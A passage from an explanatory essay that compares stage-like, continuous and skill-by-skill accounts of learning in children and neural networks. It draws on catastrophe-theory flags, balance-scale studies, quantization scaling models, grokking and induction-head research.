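Such a learner could pass a simple test for abruptness without changing qualitatively, so psychologists who believed in stages needed a stricter test.

### The cusp model

Van Der Maas and Molenaar took their signs of a genuine jump from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how smooth changes in a system's conditions can make its behaviour jump. They explain the model they used, the cusp, in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (1995). It has one behavioural variable X, such as a test score, and two control variables, a and b, which change smoothly. The system tends toward low points of the function

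V = X⁴/4 − aX²/2 − bX

One can picture V as the height of a landscape and X as the position of a ball that rolls downhill. The ball can rest where the slope is zero, which means

X³ − aX − b = 0

If a is negative, there is only one such point. With a = −3, for example, raising b from −4 to 4 moves the ball smoothly from X = −1 to X = 1.

With a = 3, there are two valleys when b is between −2 and 2. Suppose b starts at −3, where there is only the lower valley and the ball sits in it. As b rises past −2, a second valley appears, but the ball stays in the first. At b = 2, the first valley disappears and the ball rolls from X = −1 to X = 2. If b then falls, the ball stays in the upper valley until b = −2, where it drops from X = 1 to X = −2. In general, there are two valleys when 27b² is less than 4a³.

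For conservation of liquid, van der Maas and Molenaar used cognitive capacity and the misleading appearance of the glasses as the two control variables, a choice they call preliminary. In their model, a child can become steadily more capable and still switch suddenly from judging the amount by the liquid's height to understanding that it stays the same.

The cusp model predicts eight signs of a transition, called catastrophe flags.

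| Flag | What one should observe |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Behaviour moves quickly from one level to another while a and b change smoothly |
| Bimodality | Scores from many learners bunch at two levels |
| Inaccessible region | Hardly any scores fall between the two levels, because states there are unstable |
| Hysteresis | The jump up and the jump down happen at different values of the control variable |
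| Divergence | Learners that start out almost alike, and go through the same changes in conditions, end up at different levels |
| Anomalous variance | Behaviour becomes much more variable near the transition, for example by alternating between strategies |
| Divergence of linear response | A small disturbance has an unusually large effect near the transition |
| Critical slowing down | Behaviour takes unusually long to settle after a disturbance near the transition |

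The last two follow from the shape of the valley. With a = 3, the lower valley is steep-sided at b = 0 but almost flat by b = 1.9, just before it disappears. The same small push then moves the ball about five times as far as at b = 0, and if the ball's speed depends on the slope, it also takes about five times as long to return.

In conservation research, Van der Maas and Molenaar consider two of the flags, a sudden jump and bimodality, necessary but not sufficient, because rapid continuous growth can look much the same. They consider two others, hysteresis and divergence, stronger evidence because ordinary models of growth do not predict them. They recommend finding as many flags as possible.

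Their own study shows why a jump alone is weak evidence. They gave 101 children a computer test of conservation in 11 sessions over seven months, and 24 of the children improved sharply. When they lined up these children's scores at the point of transition, a simple step fitted the scores better than a polynomial curve with six powers of time. This is good evidence of rapid change, but they had picked out the children who improved sharply, and the sessions were about three weeks apart, so smooth improvement over two weeks could also look like a step.

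Like the continuous view, the cusp model assumes smooth underlying causes, so the two sides disagree about whether behaviour also changes smoothly. Showing that a network's parameters change in small steps does not refute the model. Someone who holds the continuous view also has to show that behaviour passes through intermediate states, such as partial sensitivity to distance.

### No jumps in the network, some in children

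Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, trained a replica of McClelland's network and applied tests based on catastrophe theory. They found no evidence of stage transitions and concluded that networks of this kind could not reproduce the positive results of similar tests on children. In another experiment, on a task where the rule for correct choices changes partway through, they found that the network learned links between stimuli and responses rather than general rules.

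The psychologists who defended stages in children denied that neural networks had them, which is an awkward precedent for people who see stages in training today.

The evidence about children came mainly from Jansen and van der Maas's *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001). They gave 314 children aged 6 to 10 a booklet of balance scale problems and looked for five of the flags. To test for hysteresis, they used nine problems with equal weights on both sides. The distance between the two positions grew from one peg to five and then shrank back to one, making distance more noticeable and then less so.

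A child who ignores distance answers "balance" every time, which is always wrong. A child who starts answering correctly at a difference of four pegs and continues until the difference has shrunk to three shows hysteresis. If the child answers correctly from some point until the end, the researchers count a sudden jump. A child who switches at the same difference in both directions shows what the researchers call a Maxwell pattern. Someone who simply notices large differences and misses small ones would be expected to show this pattern.

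Schapiro and McClelland counted 7 children who showed hysteresis, 26 who showed a sudden jump and 11 who showed a Maxwell pattern. In a control test that changed the shade of the weights but not the distances, 9 children showed a sudden jump and none showed the other patterns. Scores on the other problems were bimodal, with relatively few between the two peaks. Of the five flags, only divergence did not appear, and Jansen and van der Maas concluded that the other four strongly supported a discontinuous change from Rule I to Rule II.

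The evidence looks weaker in the individual patterns. Half of the 26 sudden jumps were the smallest possible, with the child getting only the first problem wrong, at a difference of one peg. Only 11 children jumped at a difference of four or five pegs. Hysteresis, the flag that should count most, appeared in seven children, about 2%, and in three of them the two switching points were only one peg apart.

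In a short test before the main one, a child using Rule I should have scored 1 and a child using Rule II should have scored 4, but about 13% of the children scored 2 or 3. Schapiro and McClelland see these intermediate scores as a sign of partial sensitivity to distance, which strict use of either rule would not produce.

They also cite earlier studies that did not depend on these flags. Children are more likely to answer in line with a more advanced rule when the difference in torque is large, and they seem to combine weight and distance by degrees when experimenters allow graded answers. Defenders of rules reply that the torque effect appears only when the difference is extreme, but Schapiro and McClelland think the data show it throughout the range.

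### A continuous network with the same flags

Schapiro and McClelland first gave the original network almost the same test. They trained it ten times and tested it after each of 56 passes through the data, treating each of the 560 test sessions as one child. The scores were bimodal but showed no hysteresis or sudden jumps.

The test could not have found hysteresis, because the researchers had frozen the connections and the network kept no trace of earlier problems, so it always gave the same answer to the same problem. The lack of hysteresis is therefore not evidence of how abruptly the network changed during training. Testing that would require changing a condition of training, such as the mix of problems, and then slowly changing it back. Researchers have since looked for catastrophe flags in modern networks.

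Schapiro and McClelland then made two additions that took effect only during the test. They added random noise to the units' inputs, and they let the network's attention to weight and distance change after each problem. In the equation for a hidden unit,

activation = 1 / (1 + exp(−g × input))

the number g controls attention. The two weight units share one value of g and the two distance units share another. Both start at 1 in every test session. After each problem, the program treats the network's own answer as correct and adjusts both values to make the outputs more definite. If the outputs are 0.83 and 0.21, for instance, the answer is "left side down", so the program adjusts g to move them toward 1 and 0.

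Suppose the network barely answers correctly when the difference reaches three pegs. The program may then increase its attention to distance. When the difference shrinks back to two pegs, the network may still answer correctly, although it failed at two pegs on the way up. This produces hysteresis even though the network has no rule to switch on or off.

| Pattern | Children | Original network | Extended network |
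|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Maxwell pattern | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The researchers tested the extended network in 1,680 sessions. Its scores were also bimodal, and like the children, it improved slightly from the test before the main one to the test after it. Most of its jumps happened when the difference in distance was small. Schapiro and McClelland concluded that gradual change can account for nearly all of the children's data.

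They acknowledge that a few children changed more than the network did. "A few" is fair as a share of all the children, but most children did not change at all. Of the 54 who scored 1 on the earlier test and improved on the later one, 20 went straight to a score of 4, as expected if they had switched from Rule I to Rule II. The network made that jump in only 7 of 65 comparable sessions, and adding more noise did not help. The continuous model explains the children who moved partway better than it explains these 20.

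An earlier version of the extended network gives a clearer reason to be careful with the flags. There, the program adjusted the connections themselves, again treating the network's answers as correct, so the network came to prefer whichever side it had been choosing. It showed many cases of hysteresis and sudden jumps, but its performance got worse because the correct side was different in the final test. A bias toward left or right had produced flags that were supposed to indicate a better understanding of distance.

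So the flags alone do not prove that a learner has moved from one discrete rule to another. The extended network may still be discontinuous in some sense, because each answer makes similar answers more likely, and such feedback often gives smooth equations two stable states. A supporter of the cusp model could say that Schapiro and McClelland had found a mechanism for it. Schapiro and McClelland's best argument against this is that the network usually moved to intermediate scores and showed only slight hysteresis.

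### The reply from the rule-based side

Rule-based models can produce the same patterns. Van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas (2003), in *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task*, built a model that either uses distance or ignores it completely. It starts to use distance when the difference in distance is noticeable enough, and using it once makes it easier to use again. Depending on how strong this effect is, the model shows a Maxwell pattern, hysteresis or a sudden jump. Schapiro and McClelland object that nobody had checked whether it produced each pattern as often as children do. Still, two models with opposite assumptions can both produce these patterns, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

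Siegler later proposed a compromise in which children have several rules at once and the probability of using each one changes gradually. The average score could then rise smoothly even though each answer came from a discrete rule. Schapiro and McClelland reply that this still doesn't explain why larger distances make a child choose the more advanced rule.

The critics' other arguments concern what networks learn. Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, called Siegler's way of assigning children to rules arbitrary and preferred to estimate statistically how many distinct patterns of answers the data required. By this method, the answers of McClelland's network did not fall into rules at all. Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, studied a different kind of network,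 which adds hidden units as it learns. It acquired some rules that people use, but it did not master torque and tended to acquire rules that nobody had seen in people.

Shultz and Takane (2007), in *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, answered that the statistical method tends to find small, unreliable classes. Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen (2007), in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, thought the method's shortcomings were less severe. If a network learns the wrong rules, as the critics say, it is a poor model of children, but it might still have stages of its own.

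Another challenge comes from *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007), a study of 420 children. Some of the children worked through problems in which the difference in distance became more noticeable. Nearly half of those who had been using Rule I moved to Rule II, whether or not the experimenter showed them the correct answers, compared with about 6% in a control group that received no feedback. Across the whole study, 35 children moved from Rule I to Rule II, and 29 of them were still using Rule II two weeks later.

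When this study appeared, networks such as McClelland's could not learn without correct answers. The extended network can improve during a test without them, but its attention returns to normal before the next session, so it would lose the improvement that most of these children kept. A network that also stored some of the change in its connections might do better, although the version that learned a preference for one side shows that this is not straightforward.

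Jansen and colleagues regard the move from Rule I to Rule II as discontinuous, but think the move from Rule II to Rule III is probably gradual, because children alternate between the two rules and already pay some attention to distance when using Rule II. They also doubt that Rule III is a proper rule. In their study, 19 of the 23 children who moved from Rule II to Rule III were back at Rule II two weeks later.

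## The case for many separate transitions without general stages

Even if the move from Rule I to Rule II is a genuine jump, it is a jump in one skill, and the child may not change in any other way at the time. On the third view, a neural network may similarly learn many skills abruptly but at different times, so the network as a whole is never in a stage.

### A smooth curve made of steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues gave the best-known version of this view in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly as networks grow or train for longer, while particular abilities often appear suddenly. They proposed that networks learn indivisible units, which they called quanta, each of which might be a fact or a small algorithm.

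Their model makes three assumptions. A network either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Finally, the k-th most common quantum helps with a share of the samples proportional to

k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number. If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the samples that need it, a network with the first n quanta has a remaining loss roughly proportional to n^(−α).

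Suppose α = 1, so the second quantum is a quarter as common as the first and the third a ninth as common. Each sample needs one quantum, and its loss falls from 1 to 0 when the network learns that quantum. Suppose also that the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, and that the network learns the first at step 100.

| Quantum | Share of samples | Step when learned | Average loss afterwards |
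|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60.8% | 100 | 0.392 |
| 2nd | 15.2% | 400 | 0.240 |
| 3rd | 6.8% | 900 | 0.173 |
| 4th | 3.8% | 1,600 | 0.135 |
| 5th | 2.4% | 2,500 | 0.110 |
| 10th | 0.6% | 10,000 | 0.058 |

The first drop would be obvious on a graph. The tenth lowers the average loss only from 0.064 to 0.058, although the loss on the affected samples falls abruptly from 1 to 0. If the researchers saved checkpoints only at steps 5,000 and 10,000, they would see three such drops as one small improvement.

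A smooth average is therefore no evidence of whether a network learns each skill gradually or in a sudden jump, since both patterns can add up to a smooth curve. Telling them apart requires looking at the skills separately.

Michaud and colleagues did this with 500 artificial tasks. In each task, the network received a string of 100 bits and had to say whether the number of ones at three positions specific to that task was odd or even. Knowing two of the three bits does not help, so each task leaves little room for partial success. Some tasks were much more common than others. The loss on each task stayed level and then dropped, at a different time for each task, while the average loss fell smoothly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) ran a similar experiment with 64 tasks in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, and found that the fall in the average loss was 22.6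 times as broad as the fall on the median task.

The evidence from language is less clear. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one run. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but more often it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta. However, they call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest, and say that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. If researchers can explain any gradual curve as a sum of unseen jumps, the hypothesis is very hard to refute unless they can identify the quanta independently.

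### When one skill finishes before the next begins

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out the timing of these jumps for a simplified learner. The skills are already built into it, and it only has to learn how strongly to use each one. The strength of skill k is the product of two parameters and should reach a target S. The equations are those of the two connections in a row from the previous section, except that learning is also faster for more common skills. After training for a time T, the strength R_k is

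R_k(T) / S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) · exp(−2η · p_k · S · T))

where p_k is the skill's share of the samples and η is the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve, and a rarer skill has the same curve stretched over a longer time.

Nam and colleagues say that a skill emerges when it reaches a small fraction ε of its target, for example 5%. Its saturation time is how long it then takes to get from ε to 1 − ε. They call training "stage-like" when

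saturation time of skill k < emergence time of skill k+1 − emergence time of skill k

In other words, the learner finishes one skill before it noticeably begins the next. Let A = ln(S/R(0) − 1), where R(0) is the initial strength (the same for every skill), and let E = ln(1/ε − 1). Putting their formulas for the two times into the condition gives

2E < (A − E) · [(1 + 1/k)^(α+1) − 1]

The left side is constant, but the expression in square brackets shrinks roughly as (α+1)/k, so for any given initial strength, the condition fails once the skills are rare enough. With α = 0.6 and ε = 5%, the learner finishes the first skill before starting the second if the initial strength is below about 1/346 of the target. Finishing the second before starting the third requires an initial strength below about 1/12,000 of the target, and finishing the fifth before starting the sixth requires one below about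 1/675,000,000. A learner with hundreds of skills would spend most of its training with several transitions under way at once.

The model does well on real networks trained on the same kind of task. Nam and colleagues set one constant using a network that learned a single parity task, then predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of five such skills. The real network began to learn each skill at about the predicted time but took longer to finish, because several hidden units contributed to each skill and learned at different rates. The learning of different skills is therefore more likely to overlap than the formula suggests.

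Even when the condition holds, these are stages only in a weak sense. A network that has learned three parity tasks need not be organised differently from one that has learned two. Fischer and Bullock likewise said that learning to add is not a new level of development in children. The skills are also independent by design, because each input requires exactly one of them, so the model can't show whether the skills used in language are independent.

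### Breakthroughs that the loss curve conceals

For language, nobody has a complete list of skills to track. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to find skills by splitting up the loss. Each stretch of training moves the parameters in many directions at once. For each token and each direction, they calculated

contribution to the change in loss ≈ slope of the token's loss along the direction × distance moved along it

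and added a small correction for curvature. Adding up the contributions over training gives a separate curve for every token in every direction. They chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints. A clustering program then grouped tokens with similar curves, on the assumption that these tokens depend on the same skill.

They first tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that added three-digit numbers. They knew which digits of each answer required carrying a 1, so they could check whether the method found this skill. When they clustered the ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the positions of the digits, and carries made up at most 51% of any group. When they clustered the decomposed curves, the best group was 97% carries. Some of this improvement may come from having up to 50 directions to search for a good group. But when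 they split the loss by 50 individual parameters instead, the best group was only 79% carries.

They also looked for breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, and found them in 35.5% of the groups, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. But they defined a breakthrough as the time when a curve bends most, and even a very smooth curve has such a time. The result therefore shows that some changes came late, but doesn't show that they were abrupt. When they used random directions instead, the best group still had 90% carries, but only 3% of the groups had a late breakthrough.

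The researchers then trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions they kept, at least one group had a simple grammatical description. One group, for example, contained places where "to" or "from" comes after the first clause of a sentence. Many of the groups look sensible, but this time there were no known correct answers to check them against, and the researchers chose the final labels by hand.

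Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that a breakthrough suggests a concept that the model either knows or doesn't know, "with little middle ground". This is hard to infer from the decomposition alone, because a sudden fall in loss along one direction can coincide with a rise along another, in which case the model's predictions may hardly change.

### Skills that depend on one another

Minniti and colleagues extend the quantization model to skills that build on each other. In their theory, a network tends to learn a skill earlier if many examples require that skill and if the network's existing skills make it easy to learn. For example, x⁸ may be very hard for a network to learn directly, but much easier once the network can square a number.

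In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining its own parity with one shared by several tasks. On one task, the loss fell to a plateau when the network learned the task's own parity, and fell again when it learned the shared one. Learning a shared parity could complete several tasks at once, so some skills should improve together even if training consists of many separate transitions without general stages.

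They also trained a small transformer to write numbers as English words and looked for the units it had learned. The network acquired three of the 13 candidate units almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint, and the rest in separate bands between about 250 and 1,500 steps. Their method assumed that each prediction either uses a unit or doesn't, but it did not force the network's acquisition of a unit to look sudden. They have not yet tested the theory on natural language and say it is unclear how far it applies to complex skills that may develop gradually.

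*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. The models reached a fixed level of accuracy at very different times on different tasks. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. This would be expected if models learn skills separately, but the time at which a model reaches a threshold does not show how suddenly it improved. The study's checkpoints, about 20 per model and roughly 20 billion tokens apart, were also too widely spaced to establish whether the improvements were sudden.

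Some evidence also suggests that skills are not independent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the original quantization model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps, so the time to learn a skill is probably not just inversely proportional to how common it is.

A stronger challenge comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces a whole answer and receives a reward if the final result is correct. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) simulated this process with a simple network of reasoning steps. Separate solution paths formed first, then merged where they shared steps and competed where they needed different ones. By step 800, they had become a single connected structure.

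A language model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same two overall phases, rapid improvement followed by slower improvement. It also learned to solve some problems and then lost the ability, as one would expect if solutions compete. A short period of training on worked solutions helped when Hu and colleagues applied it between the two phases but did harm when they applied it later. The effect therefore depended on the state of the whole model, which is hard to explain if the model is only a collection of separate skills. However, the researchers observed the merging itself only in the simulation and in a tiny transformer trained on a sliding puzzle, not in the language model.

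### Uneven development in children

Psychologists reached a similar position when the evidence for general stages weakened. Fischer and Bullock report that uneven development, which Piaget called horizontal décalage, seems to be the rule. They think it may become more common once children reach school age and begin to specialise. Within one domain, though, abilities often develop in an orderly sequence. With a ball of clay, for example, children typically grasp conservation of amount first, then weight, then volume.

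Flavell (1982), in *On Cognitive Development*, reasoned that if general stages exist, a child's thinking should be about equally mature in different situations, or "homogeneous". He gave reasons why it might not be. Skills may develop without helping one another, and there may be nothing they all depend on that would make them develop together. People may also have evolved to cope with some tasks earlier or more easily than others. But he thought other factors make thinking more homogeneous, so a child's mind could look more uniform in some conditions than in others.

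The same could be true of networks. In the quantization model, the first few skills are so common and so far apart that early training would look like a series of stages, while later training would look continuous. This would fit the findings of Hoogland and colleagues, who saw clear changes early in a language model's training but no significant change in the last two thirds.

Children's behavior also gives reason to doubt that a single skill arrives all at once. Willingham (2008) points out in *What Is Developmentally Appropriate Practice?* that a child may do the same task in two different ways on successive days. If networks are similarly inconsistent, it would be too simple to call a skill either present or absent, even for one task.

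### Where the three views disagree

On the third view, sudden changes occur but do not add up to a reorganisation of the whole network. Its supporters disagree with the continuous view mainly about how single skills develop. The solvable model could support either side, because its skills can appear quickly after a long delay, but each one grows smoothly through every intermediate strength. The three views differ on seven points.

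| Point | Real stages | Continuous change | Separate transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | The whole network adopts a different kind of solution | The network gets better by degrees | The network gains new skills one at a time |
| Speed | Transitions are short compared with the periods around them | Change may be fast but passes through intermediate states | Each skill arrives quickly, while the average improves smoothly |
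| Concurrence | Many behaviours and structures change together | Changes overlap without a common turning point | Only skills that share a part change together |
| Coherence | The parts form one organised whole | The parts adjust gradually and to different degrees | Small groups of parts form separately |
| Order | Every run follows the same sequence, because each stage prepares the next | The order reflects what is common or easy in the data | The order depends on frequency and prerequisites, so different data can change it |
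| Method | Segmentation can find boundaries that already exist | Segmentation cuts a smooth curve into convenient pieces | Single skills have boundaries, but the run as a whole does not |
| Explanation | A network's stage helps to explain what it can do and learn next | Stages are names for parts of a gradual process | The skills a network has explain its behaviour, and a stage adds nothing |

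## Is the change at a boundary one of kind or of degree?

The real-stages and continuous views differ on whether a network's solution changes in kind at a stage boundary. Researchers often call changes in training "qualitative", but they mean at least three different things by it.

| Meaning | What is new | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| New rule | How the outputs depend on the inputs | Test inputs on which the old and new rules give different answers |
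| New mechanism | The internal computation that produces the outputs | Take the computation apart, then remove or replace pieces of it |
| New geometry | The shape of the loss landscape around the parameters | Estimate the LLC or another measure of shape |

Siegler's balance scale test compares patterns of errors to detect a new rule. Piaget proposed his mental structures as mechanisms. A boundary at a plateau in the LLC curve marks a change in the geometry of the loss landscape, and further evidence is needed to show that the rule or mechanism changed too. In stage LR4 of the regression transformer, for example, the geometry changed a great deal but the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed.

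### Grokking in modular addition

Sometimes a network fits its training examples perfectly, keeps failing on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly gets those right. Researchers call this grokking. It looks like a change from memorising answers to understanding a principle, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it that way.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

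The finished network adds by rotation. It turns each number a into an angle of 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called a frequency, and represents that angle by its sine and cosine. It then uses the standard trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle for a + b. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

which is largest when c is the correct remainder. A single frequency would not be reliable. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's score of 1. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores only about 1.4.

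A sum of such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. This is strong evidence about the mechanism, because the researchers changed the computation and saw the expected effects.

They then used the same operations to follow the mechanism through training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it measures how well the rotation mechanism works alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network performs without the mechanism. They also tracked the sum of the squared weights, which a penalty called weight decay pushed down during training.

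| Period | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs | Squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high | – |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Stays high | Fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly | Fall sharply |

The rotation mechanism is different in kind from a memorised list of answers, but it grew over about 8,000 epochs in which the network's accuracy barely changed on either the training pairs or the new ones. The mechanism started to form at the epoch 1,400 boundary, but the network did not yet follow a new rule. The new rule appeared just after the epoch 9,400 boundary, when accuracy on the new pairs jumped, and by then the mechanism was already in place.

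*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution that drowns out the general one. This could produce a jump. Suppose the rotation mechanism adds 1 to the correct answer's score, and the memorised solution adds an independent random amount to each of the 113 scores. If the random amounts have a standard deviation of 1, the correct answer scores highest about 8% of the time. If the standard deviation falls to 0.25, it scores highest about 91% of the time. The network goes from usually wrong to usually right because the noise weakens, while the mechanism stays the same.

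Nanda and colleagues concluded that during grokking, the network gradually amplifies the new mechanism and then removes the old one. This supports the continuous view of how the change happens and the real-stages view of what changes. Grokking also depends on training conditions. The network did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint, and with enough training data, the losses on the training pairs and the new pairs fell together.

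A later paper, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), studies a simpler two-layer network and attributes its frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some frequencies win out because the random initial parameters happened to favour them. If the same is true of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the new mechanism grew from small differences present at the start, which makes it harder to say when it came into existence.

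### Simple statistics before induction

The early language-model stages, in which the model moved from pairs of tokens to induction, are difficult to analyse because natural text contains so many patterns. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) used a much simpler task. Each training sequence came from a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Every sequence had its own randomly chosen probabilities, so a two-layer transformer had to estimate them from the sequence.

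One strategy is to count how often each symbol has appeared. A better strategy is to look only at what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Suppose there are two symbols and the sequence so far is 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0. Four of the nine symbols are 1s, so simple counting gives a probability of about 44% that the next symbol is 1. The better strategy uses

(times j has followed i + 1) / (times any symbol has followed i + number of symbols)

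and gives (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 83%. These are different rules, since shuffling the earlier symbols would change the second prediction but not the first.

Edelman and colleagues measured how far the transformer's predictions were from those of each strategy during training. The model briefly predicted all symbols equally, then came close to simple counting, and its loss levelled off. Then the loss dropped again as its predictions moved from simple counting toward the better strategy. The attention patterns also changed from uniform to those of an induction mechanism that counts all earlier matches, so in this case a new rule and a new mechanism appeared at about the same time.

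Piaget thought that each stage prepares the next, but simple counting may have delayed the better strategy here. When the researchers changed the training data so that simple counting was useless, the transformer learned the better strategy faster and without a long plateau, even when they tested it on the original kind of data.

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why a network might stay at a simple solution for so long. For each parameter, the slope of the loss is an average over sequences of

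(predicted probability − true probability) × sensitivity of the log prediction to the parameter

summed over the possible next symbols. Suppose the best prediction requires the last two symbols, but the network's predictions and their sensitivity to every parameter depend only on the last one. Its prediction will be too high for some sequences and too low for others. If it is right on average for each last symbol, these errors cancel and the slope is zero. No small adjustment then gives a first-order improvement, although a much better solution exists. Varre and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer has nearly flat points of this kind at each simpler solution, in the limit of very long sequences and large parameters.

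They also trained the simplified transformer on a task that required the last two symbols. On the main plateau, both heads in its first layer attended to the previous symbol. Later, one head still attended to that symbol, while the other had shifted to the one before it. This is the best evidence so far that geometry, mechanism and rule can change together, because a proof ties the flat points to particular strategies. However, the proof concerns the slope of the loss, not the LLC, and it does not describe how training gets from one flat point to the next.

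The strategies are also less separate than their names suggest. In Varre and colleagues' construction, the second layer gives more weight to earlier positions whose preceding symbols match the end of the sequence. One can write the weight as proportional to

exp( c₁ × [last symbol matches] + c₂ × [second-to-last symbol matches] )

where each bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If both constants are 0, the network simply counts symbols. If c₁ is large and c₂ is 0, it uses only the last symbol, and if both are large it uses the last two. But c₂ can take any value in between. At c₂ = 1, a position where both symbols match counts 2.7 times as much as one where only the last symbol matches, and at c₂ = 5 it counts 148 times as much. A network could move from one strategy to the other without ever switching.

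*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) argues that induction heads do blend strategies in this way, by combining evidence from partial matches. The names for the pure strategies are still useful, because the experiments with plateaus show that training can stay near those strategies for a long time. But the intermediate strategies are equally possible.

### Whether the old solution is replaced or outweighed

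If a network keeps its old solution and adds a stronger one, its behaviour can change in kind while only the proportions of the two solutions change inside it. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) tried to measure these proportions in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 Markov chains. A network could memorise the chains, since they recurred during training, and guess which one had produced the current sequence (retrieval), or it could estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself (inference). Each method could use counts of single symbols or of pairs, giving four strategies.

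At each checkpoint, the researchers looked for the mixture

prediction ≈ w₁ × strategy 1 + w₂ × strategy 2 + w₃ × strategy 3 + w₄ × strategy 4

that best matched the network's output, with weights that could not be negative and had to add up to 1. The fit was almost perfect. With 64 chains, the network first inferred from single symbols and then from pairs. After about 1,000 steps, the weight slowly shifted to retrieval from pairs, which did better on the chains used in training but worse on unfamiliar ones. The mixture weights, fitted only on familiar chains, correctly predicted how performance on unfamiliar chains would rise and later fall. In another setting, the loss on familiar chains fell smoothly while the dominant strategy changed.

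This looks like one mechanism coming to outweigh the others. But matching the network's output with a mixture of four mechanisms does not prove that the network contains four separate ones, since a single mechanism could produce blended predictions. The researchers' evidence from inside the network is preliminary. They could reconstruct the memorised chains from its neurons after retrieval had taken over, but not while inference from pairs was dominant. Retrieval may therefore have formed late, rather than existing earlier and being outweighed.

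In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined the mechanism more directly by swapping parts of the network between checkpoints. Their two-layer transformer saw two labelled images of handwritten characters, then had to label a third image from the same class as one of them. Each of the 12,800 classes always had the same label in training. The network could therefore copy the label of the matching image, or remember the label for the third image's class and select it from the two shown.

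Both strategies give the right answer on every training problem, so the researchers tested the network with the two labels swapped. At first, it mostly copied the label next to the matching image. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, but the network increasingly chose the remembered label. By the end, it always chose the remembered label on the swapped problems.

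To find out what had changed, Singh and colleagues took the second layer from the end of training and put it into every earlier checkpoint. This made little difference, except in checkpoints from before the network had learned either strategy. When they kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the rest of the network from later ones, the network's behaviour stopped changing. So the change of strategy had happened in the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The induction heads in the second layer remained but now served a different strategy.

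A network may largely remove its old solution or reuse part of it. In modular addition, the network gradually stopped relying on its memorised answers and then largely removed them. In Singh and colleagues' network, the two strategies coexisted for a long time, and the later one reused half of the earlier one's machinery. Whether this counts as a new mechanism depends on the level of description. The network as a whole computed its answers in a new way, but most of the second layer's work was the same as before.

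### Smooth growth in language pretraining

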